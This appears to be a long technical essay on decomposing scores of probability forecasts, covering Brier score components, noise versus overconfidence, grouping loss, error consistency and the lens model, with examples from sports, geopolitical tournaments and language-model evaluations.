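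In *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes*, Foulley (2021) applied Yates's decomposition to a statistical model's forecasts of 384 Champions League matches and described the scatter as "noise". The scatter was 0.0413 for home wins, 0.0031 for draws and 0.0336 for away wins. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same slopes would have had slightly more scatter in each case (0.0451, 0.0037 and 0.0352). These figures give no reason to suspect noise, although slight underconfidence could be masking a small amount.

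We can add real noise to the calibrated system by tossing a coin for each case, then adding 0.1 to the report for heads and subtracting 0.1 for tails. The Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.17. Miscalibration is now 0.01 and resolution is still 0.09, so Murphy's terms match those of the overconfident and underconfident systems. The slope stays at 0.36, and scatter rises from 0.0576 to 0.0676. Only the extra 0.01 of scatter is noise, and the overconfident system has more scatter, 0.1024, even though its reports contain no noise.

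Subtracting the scatter expected from a calibrated system correctly leaves 0.01 for the noisy system, but it also leaves 0.04 for the overconfident one, whose excess scatter comes entirely from exaggeration. Separating noise from exaggeration requires assumptions about how the reports arise. Merkle and Hartman also read scatter as noise, but they warn that scatter is hard to compare across forecasters because it depends on the covariance.

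Yates's reading works best when the slope is close to zero, since a calibrated forecaster would then have almost no scatter. Yates, McDaniel and Brown asked 14 undergraduate and 17 graduate business students to forecast the stock prices and earnings of 31 companies by spreading their probability over six ranges of change for each company. Neither group could tell which companies would do better, and their median slopes were slightly negative. On earnings, the graduates' median scatter was 0.230, against 0.149 for the undergraduates, and their scores were worse (1.25 against 1.10 on a scale from 0 to 2). A forecaster who gave every range the same probability would have scored 0.83.

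More of the graduates had consulted several sources, and students who had taken more finance classes tended to have more scatter. The researchers thought the most plausible explanation was that graduates responded to cues that predicted nothing, but they could not rule out that the graduates had found useful cues and misused them. The scatter showed that the variation in the reports was unhelpful, but not where it came from.

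### Twenty basketball games

Yates's 1982 paper illustrated the decomposition with forecasts from 38 students and faculty at two Michigan universities. They predicted the winners of 20 college basketball games and gave the probability that each prediction was right. Yates converted the answers into probabilities that the home team would win. Home teams won 13 of the 20 games, so the outcome variance was 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. He examined the best forecaster, the worst, and the one ranked just above the median.

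| Forecaster | Brier score | Bias | Slope | Minimum variance | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.1762 | −0.160 | 0.280 | 0.0178 | 0.0328 |
| Just above median | 0.2434 | −0.150 | 0.026 | 0.0002 | 0.0052 |
| Worst | 0.3686 | −0.118 | −0.075 | 0.0013 | 0.0918 |

(Yates's caption gives 0.0506 as the best forecaster's minimum variance. That is the total variance of the reports, and the terms add up only with 0.0178.)

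All three underestimated the home teams, and the worst forecaster was the least biased. The middle forecaster stayed close to 50% and barely distinguished home wins from home losses. Adding 15 percentage points to each of their reports would have lowered their score to 0.2209, just better than saying 65% for every game. The worst forecaster would have scored 0.241 by giving their own average report, 53%, every time. Their actual reports varied widely and were, on average, slightly higher for home losses than for home wins.

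The best forecaster's scatter was 0.0328, less than the 0.0459 that a calibrated forecaster with a slope of 0.28 would have had, so it is not evidence of a weakness. Yates called it "quite poor" compared with the rest of the group and thought this person did well because of the slope. All these figures are rough, since each person's mean report for home losses rests on only seven games. Only four of the 38 forecasters had slopes that differed significantly from zero.

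A similar correction applies to the whole group. The average variance of people's reports was 0.0379, about ten times the average minimum of 0.0037, and Yates concluded that they scattered their forecasts "tremendously". The minimum is too strict a standard, because only someone who gave one report to every event and another to every non-event could meet it. Calibrated forecasters with the group's average slope of 0.074 would have had an average variance of 0.074 × 0.2275 = 0.0168, so the group's variance was too high by a factor of about two rather than ten.

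They performed poorly overall, with an average Brier score of 0.2527, and 15 people did worse than if they had said 50% for every game. Yates also asked them how well they knew the teams. People gave reports closer to 50% when they rated their knowledge lower, but these ratings had almost no relation to accuracy (the average correlation with the score was −0.007). So low scatter may only mean that someone feels ignorant and stays close to 50%.

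### Three terms that cannot be negative

Yates advised forecasters to keep the variance of their reports as low as their covariance allows. Hebling Vieira argues that the usual formula makes this advice hard to understand, and rewrites it as

Brier score = (sᵣ − sₒ)² + 2sᵣsₒ(1 − ρ) + bias²

where sᵣ and sₒ are the standard deviations of reports and outcomes, and ρ is the correlation between them. None of the three terms can be negative, and all of them are zero only if every forecast is perfect. Hebling Vieira concludes that forecasters should match the variability of their reports to that of the outcomes while keeping the correlation as high as possible.

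That is bad advice for anyone without perfect foresight. In the earlier example, the evidence supports a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2. The correlation is 0.6 for every pair of reports below.

| Reports | Mismatch in spread | Correlation term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

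Reports that match the spread of the outcomes must all be 1 or 0, and they get the worst score in the table. As the reports become more extreme, the mismatch in spread shrinks, but the correlation term grows because it contains sᵣ as well as ρ. With the correlation fixed, the best spread is ρsₒ, here 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is the spread of the calibrated reports.

Economists use the same identity for ordinary numerical forecasts. Polasek, in *Forecast Evaluations for Multiple Time Series*, calls it Theil's decomposition and labels its terms bias, variance and noise. The "noise" term here is 0.12 even for the calibrated system, which has no noise in it. The Economics Network notes that there are two versions of Theil's decomposition. The other version compares the spread of the reports with ρsₒ instead of sₒ:

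Brier score = (sᵣ − ρsₒ)² + (1 − ρ²)sₒ² + bias²

For the four rows of the table, the first term is 0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.04, and the second is always 0.16. This version is more useful for diagnosis because it separates the penalty for choosing the wrong spread from the limits of the evidence.

### The other slope

Medical statisticians often report a *calibration slope*, which is easy to confuse with Yates's slope. Yates's slope comes from regressing reports on outcomes, whereas the calibration slope comes from regressing outcomes on reports, usually with a logistic regression on the log odds of the reports. The ideal calibration slope is 1. A lower value means the reports are too extreme, and a higher value means they are not extreme enough.

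The two slopes can move in opposite directions. The overconfident system has a higher Yates slope than the underconfident system, 0.48 against 0.24, but a lower calibration slope, 0.63 against 1.64. In Foulley's football data, the Yates slope was 0.242 for home wins and 0.020 for draws, because the model's forecasts barely distinguished draws from other results. The calibration slopes were 1.11 and 0.93, both close to 1.

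A calibration slope of 1 doesn't guarantee good calibration either, since a system could overstate the log odds of every event by the same amount. *Use and misuse of the calibration slope* (Stevens and Poppe, 2020) reviewed 33 papers that tested prediction models and found that 17 used this slope as their only measure of calibration. Researchers often trace the slope to a paper that called it "spread".

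## Bias, information and noise

Excess scatter can come from noise or exaggeration, and Yates's terms do not distinguish between the two. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, instead assume a specific model of how forecasters arrive at their reports and estimate its parameters from reports and outcomes.

### Two coin tosses

A game illustrates the terms bias, information and noise. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which has a base rate of 0.25.

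| Forecaster | Mean report | Variance of reports | Covariance with outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Sees the first toss | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Sees the first toss, thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Sees the first toss and an unrelated one, thinks both count | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

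The forecaster who sees only the first toss reports 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head. All of this variation is information, so the variance equals the covariance. The last forecaster reports 1 after two heads and 0 otherwise. The covariance is still 0.0625, but the other 0.125 of the variance is noise, so this forecaster would score better by reporting 0.25 every time.

As before, not all scatter is noise. The forecaster who sees only the first toss has scatter of 0.042 but no noise. The unrelated toss adds 0.125 to the scatter, and all of that is noise.

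Resolution also differs from the information a forecaster has picked up, because it measures only what a user can still recover from the reports. The last forecaster has seen the same relevant toss, but resolution drops from 0.0625 to 0.021 because the unrelated toss puts promising and hopeless cases in the same group.

The reports of the forecaster with the wrong idea of the coin contain no noise, yet their variance exceeds their covariance by 0.015. This happens because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so a bias changes their variance as well as their mean. Satopää and colleagues therefore define the components of the full model on an unbounded scale.

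### The latent signal

Suppose that an event depends on the sum of all the signals relevant to it, including future ones. Call this sum Z\*. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. The model assumes that Z\* has a normal distribution with variance 1, and sets its mean so that it is positive as often as the base rate requires. The forecaster's own reading of the signals, Z, is also normal. Three parameters connect the two:

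- bias: μ = mean of Z − mean of Z\*
- information: γ = Cov(Z, Z\*), between 0 and 1
- noise: δ = Var(Z) − Cov(Z, Z\*), zero or more

The forecaster then reports Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This report is the correct probability for a forecaster with no bias and no noise, and in the model all forecasters believe they have neither.

The model's bias can differ from the mean report minus the base rate, because noise also shifts the mean report. With a base rate of 19%, no bias and noise of 0.91, the mean report is 26%, because low reports have more room to rise than to fall. An evaluator who compared only the averages would record a bias of 0.07, although in the model the whole difference comes from noise.

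The expected Brier score rises with noise and with bias in either direction, and falls with information. Satopää and colleagues give a general formula. With a base rate of 50% and no bias it simplifies to

expected Brier score = 0.25 − (1/π) arcsin(γ/√(1 + δ)) + (1/2π) arcsin((γ + δ)/(1 + δ))

Noise and information appear together inside both terms, so their effects do not add up separately. Take a forecaster with no information and unlimited noise, who says 0 or 1 at random and scores 0.5. Removing the noise first lowers the score to 0.25, and adding full information then lowers it to 0. In the other order, adding full information changes nothing while the noise remains, and removing the noise then lowers the score by the full 0.5. The model averages each effect over all possible orders, a method from game theory called the Shapley value, which gives 0.375 for noise reduction and 0.125 for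 information.

### What one report per question leaves open

Here are three invented systems that fit the model's assumptions about signals, with a base rate of 50%. System D has information of 0.2 and no noise. System E has information of 0.4 and noise of 0.4, which is redrawn on each run. System F has the same evidence as D but exaggerates, turning D's 60% into 72% and 70% into 89%.

| System | Brier score | Resolution | After recalibration | After averaging many runs |
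|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.218 | 0.032 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| E | 0.237 | 0.032 | 0.218 | 0.185 |
| F | 0.237 | 0.032 | 0.218 | 0.237 |

(The averaging is on the model's unlimited scale, not on the probabilities.)

With one report per question, E and F produce the same pattern of reports and outcomes, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. The model would estimate information of 0.4 and noise of 0.4 for both, and both values would be wrong for F. Satopää and colleagues accept this because they define noise to include overconfidence. But a developer would want to know the difference, since averaging repeated runs would greatly improve E and not improve F at all.

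D is ambiguous too. If E knew how noisy it was and made its reports less extreme to compensate, those reports would follow the same distribution as D's. The model therefore has to assume that forecasters are unaware of their noise and bias. Satopää and colleagues find this assumption plausible under a proper score, which gives forecasters a reason to remove any errors they know about.

Reports from several forecasters on each question only partly help separate noise from differences in information. If one forecaster sees the first coin toss and another sees the second, they disagree half the time even without noise. The model has parameters for how closely forecasters' reports move together, but according to its software guide on CRAN, an archive of statistical software, reports can move together because forecasters share either relevant or irrelevant signals. Separating noise directly requires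 repeated reports based on the same evidence.

### The Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project was a team in the geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Satopää and colleagues used the project's yes-or-no questions that were open for 180 days or less, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. They coded the questions so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time, and analysed forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. Each comparison covered 87 to 191 questions.

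The project had tried three ways to improve forecasts. *Training* was a tutorial on probability that covered base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence. *Teaming* let forecasters debate each other's predictions. *Tracking* picked the top 2% each year as superforecasters and had them work together the next year. The component columns below show each component's contribution as a percentage of the comparison group's expected Brier score.

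| Comparison | Actual Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Noise's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, individuals | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 89% |
| Training, teams | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 82% |
| Teaming, untrained | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 59% |
| Teaming, trained | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 45% |
| Trained teams vs superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 51% |
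| Untrained individuals vs superforecasters | 0.19 → 0.08 | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% | 50% |

Noise reduction made the largest contribution in every case, even for training, which its designers had intended to correct bias. Satopää and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are accurate more because they reduce random error than because they interpret the news unusually well.

I would be more cautious about two of these results.

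The project chose the superforecasters for their low Brier scores, and very noisy forecasters would have been very unlikely to qualify. The training result is ambiguous because the model counts overconfidence as noise, and the tutorial warned against overconfidence. Trained forecasters may have become more consistent or just less overconfident.

### Why averaging works

Averaging many people's forecasts usually beats relying on one person. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, applies the model to the same tournaments to examine why. Averaging untrained individuals' probabilities improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05 overall. Noise reduction improved it by about 0.07, while greater bias and less information worsened it by about 0.02.

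Averaging biases forecasts towards 50% because errors in reports near 0 or 1 mostly point towards the middle. Converting the probabilities to the model's unbounded scale before averaging removes almost all of this bias. Averaging also loses information because it treats every disagreement as noise, even when one forecaster knows something the others don't. Prediction markets improved all three components and gained the most information. For superforecasters, though, nothing clearly beat a plain average, which suggests that most of their remaining disagreement was noise.

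### How far to trust the estimates

The model assumes that signals are normally distributed, partly for convenience. In simulations, Satopää and colleagues recovered the true parameters reasonably well even when the signals followed a different bell-shaped distribution or when events depended on each other. They also ran a small experiment in which people predicted the moves of bots in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some people saw more rounds, some saw rounds with random errors, and some saw rounds whose errors all went in one direction. The model's estimates reflected all three manipulations.

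AI systems can depart much further from a bell shape. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models whether cancer trials would run to completion, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered 0 or 100 for 85% of them. These answers are infinite on the statistical model's scale, so an analyst has to replace them. The original analysis used 0.0001 and 0.9999, which are 3.7 units from the centre, while the aggregation study used 0.01 and 0.99, which are 2.3 units away. For a system like DeepSeek's, this choice could largely determine the estimated noise.

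The components also add up to the modelled improvement, which can differ from the observed one. With the estimates for untrained individuals and superforecasters, the model's formula gives expected Brier scores of about 0.245 and 0.130, but the actual scores were 0.19 and 0.08. The modelled improvement is about the right size, but both modelled scores are about 0.05 too high. Noise's 50% share is therefore a share of the improvement between two modelled groups that forecast considerably worse than the real ones.

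Estimates can change sign depending on how an analyst pools reports. When Turtel and colleagues applied the model to trained language models, one model's noise contribution was +1.09% with a single report per question, −1.52% with the median of five, and −0.38% with all five pooled.

### Asking the same system again

An AI system makes it possible to measure some noise without any of these assumptions, because an evaluator can put the same question to it many times. If r̄ is the average of several reports on one case with outcome o, then

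average of (r − o)² = (r̄ − o)² + variance of the reports

The variance equals the score the system loses, on average, by giving one report at random instead of the average report. Averaging n independent runs leaves 1/n of the expected run-to-run variance, so five runs give 80% of the possible gain and ten give 90%. This fits the finding in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) that returns diminish after a handful of runs.

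In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), GPT-5.1 with a search service had a Brier score of 0.1517 from single runs and 0.1417 from the average of ten. The difference implies a run-to-run variance of about 0.011, or a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Even unlimited averaging would leave a score of about 0.141.

Some run-to-run variation may be information. For example, a system forecasting whether two coin tosses both land heads could look at one toss, chosen at random on each run, and report 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head. Each report is free of noise in the model's sense, and single runs score 0.125 on average. Averaging the reports from many runs improves the score to 0.094, but a user who knew that a single 0 rules out two heads could get almost every case right. A system that finds different articles each time it searches may behave like this, so an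 evaluator who wants to measure noise should hold the search results fixed.

Repeated runs also fail to reveal any error that stays the same from run to run. Suppose the calibrated system from the previous section, which reports 0.8 or 0.2, adds 0.1 when a question has an even number of words and subtracts 0.1 when the number is odd. If word counts are unrelated to the outcomes, its Brier score rises from 0.16 to 0.17, just as it did when a coin toss decided the change. Averaging the runs would remove the effect of the coin toss but not that of the word count, because the system gives the same answer every time.

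High agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence of quality. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between survey responses rather than between repeated calls. That 96% could include information and stable reactions to irrelevant details. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that prompt formatting and the random seeds used in training also add variation, but rerunning one model with one prompt changes neither.

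Real models react to irrelevant cues in stable ways. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models on moral dilemmas, sometimes asking whether they approved of an action and sometimes whether they opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had a pull of 0.91 towards "no", where 1 is the maximum. Changing the order of the printed options showed that 0.70 of this came from the word and 0.21 from its position. These figures compare averages over many runs, so more runs would only measure the pull more precisely.

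Finding such an effect requires changing the cue while keeping the evidence the same. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) does this for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number in the prompt (the anchor). Its index divides the change in the log of the estimate by the change in the log of the anchor. If raising an irrelevant anchor from 100 to 400 moves an estimate from 100 to 200, the index is 0.5, even if the model gives the same two estimates on every run.

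## Whether different components show different strategies

Two systems can differ in their components without using different strategies. Systems A and B both score 0.21 on the same cases but differ in miscalibration, resolution, slope and scatter. Even so, A could be B with its most extreme reports made less extreme. The event happens in 35 of the 50 cases where B reports 0.9 or 0.7, and in 35 of the 50 where A reports 0.7. B's developer could therefore produce A's entire record by replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.3.

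The two systems would then consult the same evidence and weigh it in the same way. They would differ only in the last step of their strategies, where they turn a judgement into a number.

### What a difference in resolution shows

A one-to-one change of scale replaces each distinct reported probability with its own new value. This can alter miscalibration, slope, scatter and bias, which is why the overconfident and underconfident systems had different slopes on identical evidence. Resolution stays the same because the same cases share a report before and after the change.

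Merging two reports into one is different. If the two groups hold shares w₁ and w₂ of the cases and have event frequencies f₁ and f₂, merging them lowers resolution by

w₁w₂(f₁ − f₂)² / (w₁ + w₂)

Merging B's reports of 0.9 and 0.7 lowers resolution by 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.005. Merging 0.3 and 0.1 lowers it by another 0.005, so B's resolution falls from 0.05 to 0.04, the same as A's.

The formula is never negative, so no relabelling can raise resolution. If one system's resolution is higher than another's by more than sampling error can explain, its reports must contain some information about the outcomes that the other's reports lack. This is the firmest conclusion about strategy that the components support. The other system may still have had that information and lost it through rounding or random noise. Suppose A swaps 0.7 and 0.3 in a random tenth of its reports. The event then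 occurs in 66% of the cases where A reports 0.7 and 34% of those where it reports 0.3, and resolution drops from 0.04 to 0.026, even though A's evidence is the same.

To check for rounding, an evaluator can compare the two systems' reports case by case. If A reports 0.7 whenever B reports 0.9 or 0.7, and 0.3 whenever B reports 0.3 or 0.1, then A's reports are a coarser version of B's. To check for noise, the evaluator can run each system repeatedly on the same evidence and average its reports. If a gap in resolution remains after both checks, the systems most likely use different evidence or use the same evidence differently.

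### What equal components leave open

Matching components are even weaker evidence of a shared strategy than differing components are of different strategies. An evaluator can calculate every term in Murphy's and Yates's decompositions from just the reports and the outcomes. Yates called what these terms measure "external correspondence", to distinguish it from whether someone's probabilities obey the axioms of probability. The terms don't show what evidence a system used. If two systems produce each combination of report and outcome equally often, they will match on every term, on AUC and on every proper score, even if they used different evidence. More cases won't help, because they add only more reports and outcomes.

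Two systems both match System A. Each reports 0.7 for half the cases, where the event happens 70% of the time, and 0.3 for the rest, where it happens 30% of the time.

The *uniform system* receives a single clue. Whenever it reports 0.7 the true chance is 0.7, and whenever it reports 0.3 the true chance is 0.3. ("True chance" means how often the event happens among cases with the same input, so it depends on what a system receives.)

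The *mixed system* forecasts the same events from a different source, which supplies two clues. Each clue is either favourable or unfavourable, and the four combinations are equally common. The true chance is 0.9 when both are favourable, 0.5 when they conflict and 0.1 when both are unfavourable. The mixed system uses only the first clue and reports 0.7 when that clue is favourable. Half of those cases have a true chance of 0.9 and half have a true chance of 0.5, which average to 0.7.

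Other ways of using the same two clues give the same record again:

| First clue | Second clue | True chance | Mixed system | Second-clue system | Coin-tossing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Favourable | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Favourable | Unfavourable | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 or 0.3 |
| Unfavourable | Favourable | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 or 0.3 |
| Unfavourable | Unfavourable | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

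The second-clue system ignores the first clue. The coin-tossing system reads both clues and tosses a coin when they conflict. All of these systems, including the uniform one, match System A on the Brier score and on every one of Murphy's and Yates's terms, even though one of them is erratic and two of them use none of the same evidence.

### Grouping loss

What the mixed system gets wrong is to give one report to cases with different true chances. Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, made this a separate term, the *grouping loss*. (Their decomposition has four terms because they also split miscalibration in two.) Write q for the true chance in a case and f for the event frequency among all cases with the same report. For the Brier score,

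grouping loss = average of (f − q)²

and the full score is

Brier score = miscalibration + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The irreducible loss is the average of q(1 − q), which is the score a forecaster would get by always reporting the true chance. Murphy's outcome variance is the sum of resolution, grouping loss and irreducible loss, so grouping loss is the additional resolution that a system could have got from its input.

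| System | Outcome variance | Resolution | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Mixed | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The uniform system is already as good as its input allows. The mixed system could improve its score to 0.17 by reading the second clue. Recalibration would do nothing for it, since its reports already match the event frequencies. (It is calibrated only because the two kinds of case behind each report are equally common, which matters once the mix changes.)

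Silva Filho and colleagues work through an example with ten cases, three classes and known true probabilities. Their classifier gives six cases the same predicted probabilities, although two of them cannot belong to the third class and the other four cannot belong to the first. Its Brier score is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 2, made up of 0.19 for miscalibration, 0.07 for grouping loss and 0.45 for irreducible loss.

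In practice, evaluators don't know the true chances, but they can estimate a lower bound on grouping loss. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) group cases that received similar reports. They use half of the data to fit a decision tree that divides each group into regions whose event frequencies differ as much as possible. On the other half, they measure how far the regions' frequencies spread around the group's overall frequency. They then subtract the spread expected from chance alone and the spread caused by grouping slightly different reports together. The result is a lower bound because true chances may still vary within each region.

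For the mixed system, a tree that could split on the second clue would separate the reports of 0.7 into groups with frequencies of 90% and 50%, and would recover the full 0.04. A tree without access to that clue would recover none of it, so a low estimate doesn't show that a system is like the uniform one.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects. Most had substantial grouping loss, and the amount varied between networks of similar accuracy. One network, ConvNeXt, was far too confident about some kinds of image and not confident enough about others, even after recalibration made its overall reliability diagram look good. ViT, another network, was slightly more accurate and had less grouping loss. The networks had little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in their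 training data.

Unlike Murphy's terms, grouping loss shows what information a system failed to use. But it doesn't show what the system used instead, since the mixed, second-clue and coin-tossing systems all have a grouping loss of 0.04.

### Components within subgroups

Calculating the ordinary components separately for different kinds of case can identify the neglected evidence. Split the mixed system's cases by the second clue:

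| Second clue | Base rate | Mean report | Bias | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Unfavourable | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The mixed system's probabilities are much too low in one subgroup and much too high in the other, and the errors cancel in the overall figures. The same split gives a bias of zero for the second-clue system and of −0.1 and +0.1 for the coin-tossing system, so the split distinguishes three systems with identical overall profiles. The Brier score wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it is 0.21 in both subgroups.

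The evaluator has to choose the right split, though. Dividing these cases by question length would probably show nothing, and if the evaluator tries hundreds of splits, some will show large biases by chance. A bias in a subgroup also has two possible explanations, because a system that never received the second clue would produce the same table as one that received it and ignored it.

### Agreement between errors

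Comparing two systems case by case needs no theory about which clues matter. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed a measure for this, called *error consistency*, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It begins with the share of cases in which both systems are right or both are wrong, c_obs. Accurate systems agree often by chance, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂:

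c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means that the systems err on exactly the same cases, and 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance would predict. The mixed and second-clue systems each give a probability on the right side of 0.5 in 70% of cases, so the agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.58. They agree only when the clues agree, which is half the time, so κ is −0.19. Two copies of the mixed system would have a κ of 1. κ can therefore distinguish the two systems, which no comparison of their components can do. It would also distinguish DeGroot's two experts.

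Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image classifiers. One classifier, CORnet-S, had a brain-inspired design and led a benchmark for predicting the activity of neurons in the primate visual system. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, its average κ with human observers was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 0.331 between human observers. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with each other, so despite its design and benchmark result, CORnet-S's pattern of errors was much closer to a standard network's than to people's.

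High agreement doesn't prove that two systems share a strategy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two algorithms that sort a list by different methods and always return the same answer. Wrong labels in an answer key can also create agreement, since two good systems will both appear to fail on the mislabelled cases.

They also hold that zero consistency implies different strategies, but this is true only if each system is consistent with itself. Two runs of the coin-tossing system have a κ of 0.40, and two runs of a system that tossed a coin in every case would have a κ of 0. An evaluator should therefore compare the κ between two systems with the κ between two runs of each system.

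Error consistency discards the probabilities, so it treats reports of 0.49 and 0.51 as opposite answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure that keeps them. CAPA replaces c_obs with the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked one at random according to its stated probabilities, and adjusts c_exp to match. The paper found that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, a pattern that could not have been found from the models' scores alone.

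A low CAPA can mean either that two systems are different or that they are unsure. Two copies of the mixed system would have a CAPA of only 0.14, because answers picked at random with probabilities of 70% and 30% often differ even when both systems have the same probabilities. The mixed and second-clue systems have a CAPA of −0.03, so CAPA still correctly ranks the identical pair as more similar.

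### The lens model

Psychologists use the *lens model* to describe which evidence a judge relies on. Egon Brunswik developed it for visual perception, and it treats the judge as inferring something unobservable from imperfect cues. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe its first clinical application, a 1955 study in which ten psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to inkblots. The median correlation between estimates and test scores was 0.47.

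An analyst fits two regressions on the same cues, one predicting the outcome and the other predicting the judge's reports. Hall and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Error Parsing*, list the quantities that result:

- *predictability*: the correlation between the outcome and the first regression's predictions, which is the best that a weighted sum of the cues can do
- *control*: the correlation between the judge's reports and the second regression's predictions, which is high if the judge uses the cues consistently
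- *knowledge*: the correlation between the two sets of predictions, which is high if the judge weights the cues as the outcome does

If nothing outside the regressions links reports to outcomes, the three multiply to give the correlation between them. (Otherwise the equation has a further term, for skill that the regressions miss.)

| System | Predictability | Knowledge | Control | Correlation with outcome |
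|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Second-clue | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Coin-tossing | 0.57 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The uniform system has poor evidence but uses it perfectly. The mixed and second-clue systems have better evidence but weight it badly, and their regression weights show which clue each one ignores. The coin-tossing system weights the clues correctly but applies the weights inconsistently. These faults need different remedies. Replacing the coin-tossing system's reports with its own regression's predictions would improve its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19, but doing the same for the mixed system would not change its score.

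Stewart and Lusk (1994), in *7 Components of Judgmental Forecasting Skill*, connected the lens model to the Brier score. Their starting point is the skill score, which is 1 − Brier score / outcome variance, or 0.16 for all four systems here. In the notation of Theil's decomposition it equals

ρ² − (sᵣ/sₒ − ρ)² − (bias/sₒ)²

The last two terms penalize reports for having the wrong spread and the wrong average. Stewart and Lusk trace the correlation ρ to five sources: how predictable the environment is, how faithfully the available information reflects it, how well the forecaster's weights match the environment, how reliably the forecaster acquires the information, and how reliably the forecaster then processes it. Yates's terms also contain ρ, but they don't show which of the five lowers it.

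The analyst has to list and measure the cues first. That was easy with four features of inkblot responses, but a language model that reads whole articles could be using thousands. If cues are correlated, or if a judge combines them in a way that no weighted sum can capture, the weights may also misrepresent how much each cue matters.

When the judge is a language model, researchers can also examine its internal activations. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, extended the lens model by separating how a model represents a text internally from how it uses that representation to answer. Laubrock asked six open-weight models, before and after the training that turns them into assistants, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often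 ranked them backwards. The score components for those answers would look the same whether a model had failed to detect the difference or had detected it and misread it. A successful classifier shows only that the information is present, so Laubrock also swapped internal states between versions of a model to find where the answers went wrong.

### Changing the inputs

The most direct way to find out whether a system uses a clue is to change only that clue. Switching the first clue from favourable to unfavourable moves the mixed system's report from 0.7 to 0.3, while switching the second has no effect. The second-clue system responds only to the second clue. This test works even when the clues are normally correlated, because the experimenter changes one without changing the other.

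Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 language models on 500 invented scenarios. In a typical scenario, two sources disagree, and one has been right more often in the past. They swapped the two track records and measured how far each model's choices shifted towards the newly stronger source. In other versions, they varied whether several reports came from independent observations, when the events took place, and the order of the text. They also asked each model separately which source had the better record, and tested it on scenarios in which trusted evidence settled the matter.

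| Model | Identifies the better source | Correct when the matter is settled | Effect of swapping records | Effect of independence | Effect of event time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 100% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 99.7% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 |
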